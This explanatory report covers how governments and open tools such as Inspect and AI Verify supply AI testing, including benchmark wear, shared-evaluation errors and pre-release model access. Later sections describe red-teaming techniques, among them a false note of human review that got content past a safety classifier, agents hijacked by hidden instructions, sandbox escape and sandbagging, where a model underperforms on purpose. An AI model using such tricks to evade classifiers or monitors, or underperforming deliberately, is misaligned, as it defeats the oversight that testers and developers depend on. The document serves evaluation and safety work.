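# Public provision of AI testing: government evaluation institutes and open tools such as AI Verify

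## What AI assurance is and who supplies it

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence, through tests and checks, that an AI system does what its makers claim and is acceptably safe. Older industries do similar work. Drug companies run staged trials before selling a medicine, aircraft makers simulate a design before anyone flies it, and the US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the results. AI assurance is only a few years old, and much of it depends on companies' willingness to take part. Developers test their own systems, and a small number of outside organisations test them too. Since 2022 governments have paid for some of the work. They run institutes to test the strongest models, give away testing software, publish guidance and, most recently, certify private testers.

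### A model and a hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions before an operation, such as when to stop eating, which medicines to keep taking and how to move the appointment. The hospital rents a language model instead of training its own. It might rent Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which British government scientists were testing in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The hospital then builds an application around the model. Its staff write standing instructions (the system prompt) that set the chatbot's tone and limits, add a search function that finds passages in the hospital's leaflets and passes them to the model, and connect the application to the booking system.

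Model testing examines the general-purpose model before anyone builds it into a product. Testers of Argon, for example, check whether it could help an intruder break into a network, or whether a user can talk it out of its refusals. The results are the same whether the customer is a hospital or a games studio. Application testing examines the finished product, including its data, prompts and connected tools. Testers of a hospital chatbot check whether it gives the right fasting time, keeps one patient's appointment private from another, and sends anyone who mentions chest pain to the emergency department. An excellent model can still fail these tests if nobody removed last year's leaflet from its data, or if its link to the booking system gives it access to every patient's record.

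Good results for the model therefore carry over to the chatbot only in part. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that a system's outputs in the contexts tested may not predict its behaviour in others. They cite a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. That figure is old for such a fast-moving field, but the underlying problem can't be fixed quickly. They give the example of computer code that passes its tests but that users then misunderstand and apply wrongly. A patient can misread a correct answer about blood thinners in the same way, so the hospital has to keep checking the chatbot after launch, with somebody reading logs and complaints.

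The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argued that the UK's testing institute was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and that it needed to evaluate AI where it is used, alongside each sector's regulators. The UK institute still works mainly on models, while Singapore has put more of its effort into applications.

### The testers' vocabulary

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems. For the chatbot, it might be 300 questions from patients, with answers that the hospital's nurses have agreed on. Red teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its failures. For example, a tester might pose as a patient and try to get the chatbot to reveal a neighbour's appointment, or hide an instruction in a letter that the chatbot will read.

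The chatbot answers in free text, and a nurse would need days to mark a thousand answers. Testers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge makes mistakes, so careful testers compare a sample of its marks with human ones.

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to show the most it can do. It matters little for fasting times but a great deal for dangerous abilities, where a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers made too little effort. In July 2026 the UK's institute warned that tests with small computing budgets may understate the cyber risks of new models, as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute advised readers to consider the computing budget when interpreting every such result.

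A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where testers can run a model without letting it reach other systems. For example, testers of a medical booking chatbot could connect it to a dummy booking system with invented patients and watch what it does. Despite its name, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox is a programme that matches companies that deploy AI with firms that test it.

### What governments supply

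The most expensive kind of public provision is a government evaluation institute, a state body that tests AI models itself. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its staff had tested more than 30 advanced models (Beaumont, 2025). CAISI has carried out several assessments of Chinese models, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

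Free software reaches more people for less money. AISI gives away Inspect, a platform for writing and running evaluations, which it made open source in spring 2024. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, maintains two more free tools, AI Verify for checking a system against principles of good governance and Moonshot for testing language models and the applications built on them. Weidinger and colleagues list comparable tools from outside government, such as Stanford University's HELM and EleutherAI's evaluation harness.

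Guidance is even cheaper. Singapore's Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications contains advice for organisations in the hospital's position, and the AI Verify Foundation has now integrated Moonshot with it, so they also have a tool for following that advice.

The newest form is accreditation, formal recognition that a testing firm is competent within a stated scope. The AI Verify Foundation has accredited a first batch of private firms under its AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which it describes as the first of its kind in Asia.

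Anyone can use most of what these bodies produce without paying, which is the usual argument for funding them with public money. AISI's work on Argon might settle some of the hospital's worries about the model, if the institute published it. The hospital would still have to test whether the chatbot gives the right fasting time, perhaps with Moonshot and the Starter Kit, or pay a firm to do it.

### Suppliers outside government

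Developers' own teams see a model first and know it best, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. British MPs who investigated AI safety in 2026 heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Non-profits such as METR, an American organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, have no product to sell. But the MPs also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models.

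Commercial testers are usually paid by the company whose system they test, which is one reason a buyer might want somebody to vouch for the testers. Between March and May 2025, Singapore ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot with more than 30 organisations, in which specialist firms tested generative AI applications for the businesses that deployed them. Public institutes also work with such firms. AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a red-teaming exercise on AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. According to Beaumont, the exercise exposed 62,000 vulnerabilities.

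### How the public bodies began

Singapore moved first, releasing the AI Verify Testing Framework in 2022, which companies could use to assess their AI systems against 11 governance principles. The AI Verify Foundation followed in June 2023. The original framework covered what Singapore calls traditional AI, and in 2025 IMDA extended it to generative AI, which produces text or images.

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, at the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A year later, the institute recalled that "there was no playbook" for such a body. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), and the US, Japan and Singapore had their own safety institutes. In November 2024 the institutes launched an International Network to work together on testing.

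In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. The UK's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. Ministers announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Beaumont described the remit as clearer and more focused. In practice it is still fairly broad, since the institute lists among its research areas how AI might influence people's views and how society can become more resilient as AI spreads.

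The American change went further. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, his department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that days earlier Lutnick had described a place where companies could have a model checked, and added "we're not going to regulate it". By March 2026 the centre's focus areas included the spread of AI through the US economy and competition with China, along with secure deployment, according to NIST (2026).

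The centre has since changed its name again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI's official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which lists largely the same tasks as in 2025: voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assessments of foreign systems, and resistance to "burdensome" regulation abroad. The International Network has also dropped "safety" from its title and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

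### Powers and size

An institute of this kind advises but does not license models, so a British developer, or an American one selling in Britain, can release a model without AISI's approval. Shortly after AISI's founding, techUK (2024) noted that the institute meant its evaluations to serve as early warnings of harm and left the decision to release with the developer. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants a separate regulator with power to delay or prohibit a release, while AISI continues to supply the technical evidence.

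Advice can still lead developers to change a product. Beaumont describes biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic that revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks (methods that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request), and says this kind of work has led to concrete fixes. Such work depends on developers who want to hear about weaknesses in their products.

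The British and American institutes differ greatly in size. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, merged with the business department in July 2026, and AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

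CAISI received $11.0 million for fiscal year 2026, and the request for 2027 is $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* by the agency's budget officials, Gates and Szakal (2026). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding, gives the current figure as $10 million. On either figure, the centre has about an eighth of AISI's budget. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre has had no permanent director for months and that its officials have informally begun to report to a White House office.

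The centre has also become less open. In June 2026 US Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft advice about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. A hospital can use that advice, but it won't help the hospital compare two models.

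The AI Verify Foundation's home page and press list give neither a budget nor a headcount, so only the programmes indicate the scale of Singapore's effort. Few other countries have got as far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026. It found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking whether companies comply.

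## Deciding what the public should pay for

A hospital that tests its own chatbot gets most of the benefit itself and can reasonably pay for the work. The case for public funding is stronger where one body does the testing and many others can use what it produces. To find such cases, economists ask whether one person's use of a good leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether its supplier can keep out people who don't pay (excludability). A public good is neither rival nor excludable. Street lighting is an example, because a lamp lights the way for everyone who passes, whether or not they paid for it. Private suppliers tend to provide too little of such goods because they can't charge most of the people who benefit.

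### The ingredients of a test

An AI test needs software, items (the questions or tasks), access to a model and expert staff. It produces results, which the tester can publish or keep private.

| Ingredient | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep non-payers out? |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | No | Not once it is open source |
| Published results | No | No |
| Unpublished results | No | Yes |
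| Test items | Yes, because disclosure spoils them | Yes, until somebody publishes them |
| Access to models | Partly, since each test takes up computing capacity | Yes |
| Expert staff | Yes | Yes |

Software and published results are the clearest public goods. The research non-profit Epoch AI runs its coding evaluations with tools from Inspect, AISI's free platform, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. AISI loses nothing when others use Inspect. Epoch AI's own results are licensed for anyone to copy and reuse if they credit the source, according to its *Use this data*.

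Running free software can still cost a lot. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of Stanford's HELM on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours of graphics-processor time for the open ones, even though two developers waived their charges. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, compare open AI models to a free library so large that visitors must hire a private guide to find a book. Similarly, a hospital can download a testing tool for free but lack the money or knowledge to use it.

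Unpublished results are the most wasteful case, because sharing them would cost almost nothing, yet the holder can refuse. Refusing is sometimes sensible, since a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards would help attackers. But the holder is often a company with a product to sell, which gives it a commercial reason to refuse.

Developers control access to their models, and public money can't buy it if they refuse. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. Tan and colleagues add that companies may monitor testers or revoke their access, and that researchers often can't tell which version of a model they are testing. Even AISI tests new models only with their developers' consent.

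Expert staff's time is a private good. An hour that a biologist spends on one model cannot be spent on another, and any employer can outbid the state for it. Governments still have a reason to hire such people, because their work can produce public goods.

Test items are harder to classify. Any number of teams can copy a question without degrading it, but once it enters a model's training data, a correct answer may only show that the model remembers it. Published items therefore become less useful as tests, and somebody has to keep paying for new ones.

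### How a benchmark wears out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this wear with an equation for the score that an AI system gets on a benchmark:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the score and q is the system's true quality, which nobody can observe directly. Bias, ξ (xi), is a predictable gap between score and quality, which may come from contamination or from developers who train for the test. Random error is ε (epsilon). B is the benchmark's validity, meaning its power to tell one system from another, and a higher B shrinks the random error. If ε is typically 10 points, a benchmark with a B of 5 is off by about 2 points and one with a B of 2 is off by about 5. A three-point lead is therefore worth noticing on the first benchmark but means little on the second.

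A benchmark's validity is the sum of its items' contributions. Leaving aside the weight that the benchmark's makers give it, each item contributes φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ peaks where difficulty matches ability, because an item can't rank models if they all solve it or all fail it. An item with a z of 0.8 contributes a fifth of what it would if z were 0.

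So B falls as models improve, even if nothing leaks. If every model on the market correctly answers the same 290 of a benchmark's 300 questions from hospital patients, only the other ten help a hospital choose between models. If those ten leaked, the benchmark would no longer help it choose. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models passed human performance within eighteen months. Replacement questions have to be about as hard as the best models can answer. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises faster and faster with difficulty, because fewer people can write harder questions.

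One explanation for underinvestment in benchmarks is that a private producer captures only a share, α, of the value a good benchmark creates. The rest goes to researchers, regulators and buyers who read the scores without paying for them.

In an invented example, a producer can add batches of new items to a benchmark for £10,000 each. With I batches, the people who rely on the benchmark gain a total of 100√I thousand pounds, and the batches cost 10I thousand pounds. Each further batch adds less benefit than the last. An additional batch is worth 50/√I thousand pounds, which equals its £10,000 cost when I is 25. At that point the total benefit is £500,000 and the total cost is £250,000, so society is £250,000 better off.

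Now let a private producer with an α of 0.3 decide. It receives 30√I, so an additional batch brings it 15/√I, and it stops when I is 2.25. It earns £67,500 less than nothing if it tries to

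## Choosing and using open evaluation software

The hospital could download Inspect, AISI's free testing platform, today. How useful the results would be depends on what its staff put into the platform and who wrote the tests they run.

### One question in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* divides an evaluation into three main parts. The dataset is a table of test items, each with an input (the question) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for marking). The solver is the series of steps that turns a question into an answer. In the simplest case it sends the question to the model once, but it can also add instructions, ask the model to criticise its own draft or let the model use tools. The scorer marks the answer by comparing text or by asking an LLM judge.

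Here is an invented evaluation for the hospital in Python, without the opening lines that load Inspect's components:

```python
@task
def patient_questions():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("questions.json"),
        solver=[
            system_message("Answer patients' questions before surgery."),
            generate(),
        ],
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

Suppose one item in the file has the input "My operation is at 2 pm. When should I stop eating?" and the target "At 8 am, six hours before". The first step of the solver, `system_message`, puts the hospital's instruction at the start of the conversation. The second, `generate`, sends the conversation to the model and stores the reply. Say the model replies that the patient can have a light breakfast until 9 am. The scorer gives the judge the question, the target and the reply, and the judge should mark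 the reply incorrect because 9 am is an hour too late. Inspect repeats this for every item and reports the share of correct answers with a standard error, which estimates how much that share could vary by chance.

Staff start the run with a one-line command that names the model, and they can test another model on the same items by changing the name. Inspect logs each conversation and its mark. The log opens in a web browser, so a nurse who has never written code can read the breakfast answer and check whether the judge marked it correctly.

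By default, the model under test grades its own answers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial*. The judge sees the target answer, which limits grading errors, but a model that misunderstands a question may also misunderstand why its answer is wrong. Users can choose a different judge by adding a few words to the command.

This run still tests the model, with one instruction added. To test the finished chatbot, staff would have to write a solver that sends each question to the chatbot, or use a tool made for testing applications, such as Singapore's Moonshot.

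### Agents and sandboxes

An agent needs a more elaborate test because it acts as well as answers. The tutorial's example is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must find a secret string hidden on a Linux computer. The solver is a loop in which the model decides what to do, runs a command, reads the result and continues. The example allows three attempts and 30 messages. The scorer only checks whether the secret string appears in the submitted answer, so it doesn't need a judge.

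The model's commands run in a sandbox, in this case a Docker container with its own files. For larger or riskier tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025, which helps testers run many agents safely. Inspect Cyber is an add-on for writing hacking exercises. Containers are not fully secure, and in March 2026 AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of them.

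### Tools that have grown up around Inspect

Inspect Evals is a shared collection of ready-made evaluations. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* (November 2024) describes it as a joint project of AISI, the British non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. The collection includes GPQA (difficult science questions), Cybench (hacking tasks) and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. Users can run an evaluation with a single command instead of rebuilding it from a research paper.

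Inspect Scout helps testers read transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did. A long agent run can fill hundreds of pages, and a score of zero doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill, refused the task or had a broken tool. With Scout, a tester writes a question such as "Did the assistant refuse?" and a model answers it for every transcript. In October 2026 AISI added Transect, which helps testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Another library, ControlArena, is for experiments on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm.

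AISI introduced optstop in 2026 to save computing power. It stops testing where the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where the estimate is uncertain. Suppose the hospital wants to know the chatbot's accuracy to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The hospital needs about 140 independent answers on a topic where the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and about 370 where it is right 60% of the time. If testers collected 370 answers on every topic, more than half of those on the easier one would be unnecessary.

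Asking the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for writing more questions. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, recommend choosing the number of repeats, K, so that

E[σᵢ²]/K ≪ Var(x̄)

Here σᵢ² is how much a model's score on question i varies from one attempt to the next, E[σᵢ²] is its average over all questions, and Var(x̄) is how much average scores differ between questions. In an invented example with 300 questions, E[σᵢ²] is 0.04 and Var(x̄) is 0.08. The standard error is about 2.0 points if the tester asks each question once and 1.7 if they ask it five times. More repeats could not reduce it below about 1.6, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 300 questions.

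### Who uses Inspect

In a talk summarised in hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, AISI engineer JJ Allaire said the institute runs nearly all its automated evaluations on Inspect. He also listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the developers of Grok as users. Arcadia Impact, which managed the Inspect Evals collection for AISI in 2025, named AISI, CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND as its users.

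These claims come from people who build the tools or were raising money for them, so they are better evidence of who has tried Inspect than of how heavily anyone relies on it. More specific reports are stronger evidence. Michael Schmatz, an AISI researcher, wrote in support of Arcadia Impact's appeal that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, so an error in that code could have affected two governments' results.

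### Open tools from outside government

Several free tools do parts of the same work, and most users will choose between them according to the job.

| Job | Tool | Who has paid for it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running many kinds of evaluation | Inspect | The British government |
| Running standard benchmarks | EleutherAI's evaluation harness | A non-profit research group |
| Comparing models on many benchmarks | HELM | Stanford University and its funders |
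| Auditing behaviour in long conversations | Petri | Anthropic |
| Red teaming by specialists | PyRIT | Microsoft |
| Scanning for known weaknesses | garak | NVIDIA |
| Testing and red teaming applications | Promptfoo | Venture capital, then OpenAI |
| Grading a system's safety | AILuminate | MLCommons, an industry consortium |

EleutherAI's harness is enough for a standard set of multiple-choice questions, and many published scores for open models come from it. HELM is more useful for comparing published results for many models. Inspect takes longer to learn than a fixed benchmark, but it is better for testing agents or for tests that the user has to write.

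Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to test another. An "auditor" model plays a user and invents the surroundings, such as a company with a secret, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. This finds problems that a fixed list of questions would miss. The result depends heavily on the auditor's skill, so a low count of failures may mean only that the auditor missed some.

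For red teaming, garak automatically sends a model a long list of known attacks. PyRIT provides components that experienced testers can use to build their own attacks, including ones that develop over several messages. The hospital's IT staff could run garak without much training but would probably need a specialist for PyRIT.

AILuminate gives a system a safety grade, from "poor" to "excellent", based on its answers to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps part of the prompt set hidden. A buyer can understand a grade more easily than a table of scores, but a grade of "good" for a general chatbot doesn't measure whether it gives correct fasting times.

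### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Five of the eight tools in the table depend on AI companies or their trade body. Promptfoo shows how quickly an independent tool can become dependent in this way. Ian Webster started it as a spare-time project, and it grew into a company that raised about $23.4 million, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. The tool automatically sends hostile messages to an application and refines those that work. Promptfoo's own website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

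On 9 March OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, a platform on which businesses run AI agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool. They promised that it would stay open source and continue to support other companies' models. It remains under the permissive MIT licence, which lets anybody copy, change and redistribute the code.

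Under that licence, other developers could continue from the last good version if OpenAI neglected the tool or changed it to favour its own products. But they would need money and people, and the team that knows the code best now works for OpenAI. Outsiders can read every attack in Promptfoo, but they can't tell whether OpenAI has left out one that works especially well on its own models. Nothing so far suggests that it has.

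OpenAI's closure of another testing product, Evals, shows the value of having the code. Evals ran on OpenAI's own computers. Users could no longer change their tests after 31 October 2026, and the service was due to shut down on 30 November, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The company told customers to move to Promptfoo. Gonzales (2026) warned in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* that if a team didn't move in time, its automated release process might still approve a product whose tests had never run. Users of a downloaded tool can keep using their old copy, at least until something it depends on changes.

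### What free software leaves out

The hospital still has to supply everything that Inspect works on. It needs a paid account with a model provider, and the bill grows with each repeat. Asking 300 questions five times each and grading every answer with an LLM judge takes 3,000 paid model calls. Agent tests cost more, since each item can take dozens of calls. Simple questions need little computing power on the hospital's side, but Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends 100 GB of free disk space for the whole collection and warns that some evaluations need up to 32 GB of memory.

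Good test questions and people who can interpret results are harder to find than software. The nurses who agree on the right answers to 300 questions do the most valuable part of the work, and software can't replace them. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), by Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, found a similar gap before most of today's agent tools existed. The study interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and surveyed several hundred tools. Many of the tools evaluated systems, but far fewer helped people discover harms or get anybody to act on the findings. Most of the newer tools are also for evaluation.

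Maintenance is the work that users see least. Models, datasets and supporting software change, and an evaluation that nobody updates eventually fails or, worse, gives different results without warning. In 2025 a new version of a widely used data package stopped some of the collection's evaluations from running. Staff at AISI and CAISI also reported silent failures, such as badly configured tools, and checked evaluations themselves because they didn't trust the code. This duplicates work, which a shared collection ought to prevent.

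Yet the collection was short of money. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff and received funding for 1.2, down from 1.5. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering hours it needed to answer users promptly. It then raised $50,000 from individual grant-makers on the funding site Manifund. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

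The full team would have cost about £90,000 for three months, or roughly £360,000 a year, which is about 0.5% of AISI's annual budget. A government institute can evidently underfund a shared tool just as a private producer can. Maintenance is also easy to postpone because the damage appears later, in other people's results.

The maintainers have since reduced what they take responsibility for. On 8 May 2026 they stopped accepting new evaluation code into the collection, which by then held more than 120 evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. According to Inspect Evals, automated checks can block a listing if the code doesn't run, the description is inaccurate or there is a security problem, though a maintainer can waive the block. Most quality checks only inform the user.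 The new system is less work for the maintainers and stops one evaluation from breaking another, but it leaves more of the judgement to people like the hospital's IT staff.

### Errors in shared evaluations

Sharing evaluation code doesn't guarantee consistent scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark, MMLU, because testers ran it with different software. The paper's public database collects results for 22,235 models, and 98% of its entries don't identify the service or software that ran the model. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a 15-point gap between two models comes from the models or from how they were tested.

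Researchers reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the scores answer by answer. On one benchmark, a change in the order of the data meant the two runs used different questions. On another, the official answers from Pythia, a family of open models, were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On a third, the scores matched about 92% of the time, which is what the researchers would expect from ordinary randomness in the models' answers.

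Evaluation software has more places where errors can go unnoticed when it tests agents. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two public leaderboards without running any models. On one, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for the benchmark by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way, and the general agent often ended it differently. It graded 98% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51% of the general agent's, and the system recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing conversations under the same rules, the gap closed.

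Liu also found that HAL had counted some costs twice. On the other leaderboard, a newer version of the grading software misread four old files, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problems with HAL within five weeks and added warnings, but left the original numbers in place. Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the study can't show how common such errors are. Both had careful maintainers and public records, though, and leaderboards without public records can't be audited this way.

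Inspect Evals has a different weakness. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) examined a frozen copy of the collection and found that, for 110 of 124 evaluations, the available records were not enough to reconstruct a published result. Most often, nothing tied the evidence to the claim or the original answers were missing. Those results may still be correct and the code may still run new tests, but users can't check whether the original tests came out as reported.

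Where the records did exist, the conclusions sometimes depended on the counting method. AgentDojo, one of the evaluations, measures how often attackers can hijack an agent with hidden instructions. Under the published method, attacks succeeded less often against Google's Gemini 2.0 (20.8%) than against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (27.2%). Another documented method, which Qin and Tong consider disputed, reversed the order (32.0% against 19.7%). Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under both methods, so a reader could rely only on its first place in the ranking.

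Benchmark developers could prevent some of this by publishing more detail. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored twelve papers on how fully they described their tests. Agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark, and none of the agent benchmarks fully specified the software it ran on. The study is a small pilot, and its auditors aren't sure they chose the right criteria. Benchmark tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, are broken, so even a perfect run of that benchmark would give a misleading score.

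### Checks before trusting a shared evaluation

Most of these checks need a few hours and no special software.

1. Find out what the maintainers tested. For Inspect Evals, volunteers often checked a new evaluation on only 10–20% of its items or up to $100 of model calls, as Abbas and colleagues explain, so rare faults could slip through.
2. Reproduce a published score before testing a new model. Abbas and colleagues investigate any difference of more than 5% from the original. Differences are fairly common, because authors often leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.
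3. Record the exact versions of the model, the test software, the dataset and the grader. If any of them changes, run the older model again instead of comparing new scores with old ones.
4. Compare the number of items the system graded with the number it ran. Liu suggests printing this share beside every score, which would have exposed the airline error at once.
5. Read the transcripts of some failures and some successes. Look for refusals, empty answers, broken tools and correct answers that the judge rejected.
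6. Use a judge other than the model under test, and have a person mark a sample of the same answers.

Comparing two models also requires checking whether the difference in their scores could be luck. Suppose the hospital tests models A and B on the same 300 questions. A gets 270 right (90%) and B gets 261 (87%). If the staff treat these as two separate exams, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points, so they can't rule out that B is better.

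But both models answered the same questions, and Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing models question by question in that case. Suppose A was right and B wrong on 12 questions, B was right and A wrong on 3, and they did equally well on the other 285. Scoring each question as +1, −1 or 0 and averaging gives the same 3-point lead, but the interval is now about 0.5 to 5.5 points. A is probably better on questions like these. Before choosing it, the staff should read the three questions that only B got right, in case one of them was about chest pain.

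## Getting access to models before release

A hospital can test a model as soon as the developer sells access to it, but by then anyone who wants to misuse the model can buy access too. Government institutes therefore seek pre-deployment access, in which outside testers get a model before the public does. If they find a serious weakness, the developer can still fix it or hold the model back. How much they find depends on which version they get, how much of its inner workings they can inspect, and how long they have to test it.

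### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and often the chance to train the model further. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The paper counts a model with its safeguards switched off as black-box, because the tester still sees only what the model writes. But switching them off greatly changes what the tester can learn.

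| What the tester gets | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model as customers will use it | Whether a user can get past the safeguards | What the model could do without them |
| A version that doesn't refuse, with the filters off | How much dangerous help the model can give | Abilities that the testers' prompts don't bring out |
| Word probabilities and further training | Rare answers, and abilities that a little training brings out | Some hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off |
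| Full internals | Signs that a model is concealing an ability | Hard to say, since outside testers haven't tried it on closed models |

Suppose an institute sets a new model 50 hacking tasks. The model solves 6, fails 14 and refuses the other 30. If the testers have only the version customers will use, they can't tell how many of those 30 the model could have solved. So they ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. They also ask the developer to turn off its classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. If the model then solves 28 tasks, it is much more capable than it appeared, and one good jailbreak could give any user access to that ability.

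Testers who want to break the safeguards also benefit from seeing the model without them. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes giving both governments' testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected. They could develop an attack on a weakly protected version and then adapt it to better protected ones. They also saw the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether rewording a request had made it look less suspicious, even when it was still blocked. They found that a note falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material could get it past the classifier. Another of their attacks led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. This is Anthropic's own account, but the company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its product.

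Grey-box access helps most with rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, a tester who asks 50 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word can estimate the rate from far fewer attempts. Further training, or fine-tuning, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, which matters especially when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

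White-box access may be the best way to catch sandbagging, where a model performs badly on purpose. Researchers have had some success using it to detect sandbagging in open models, whose internals anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside tester trying this on a closed model.

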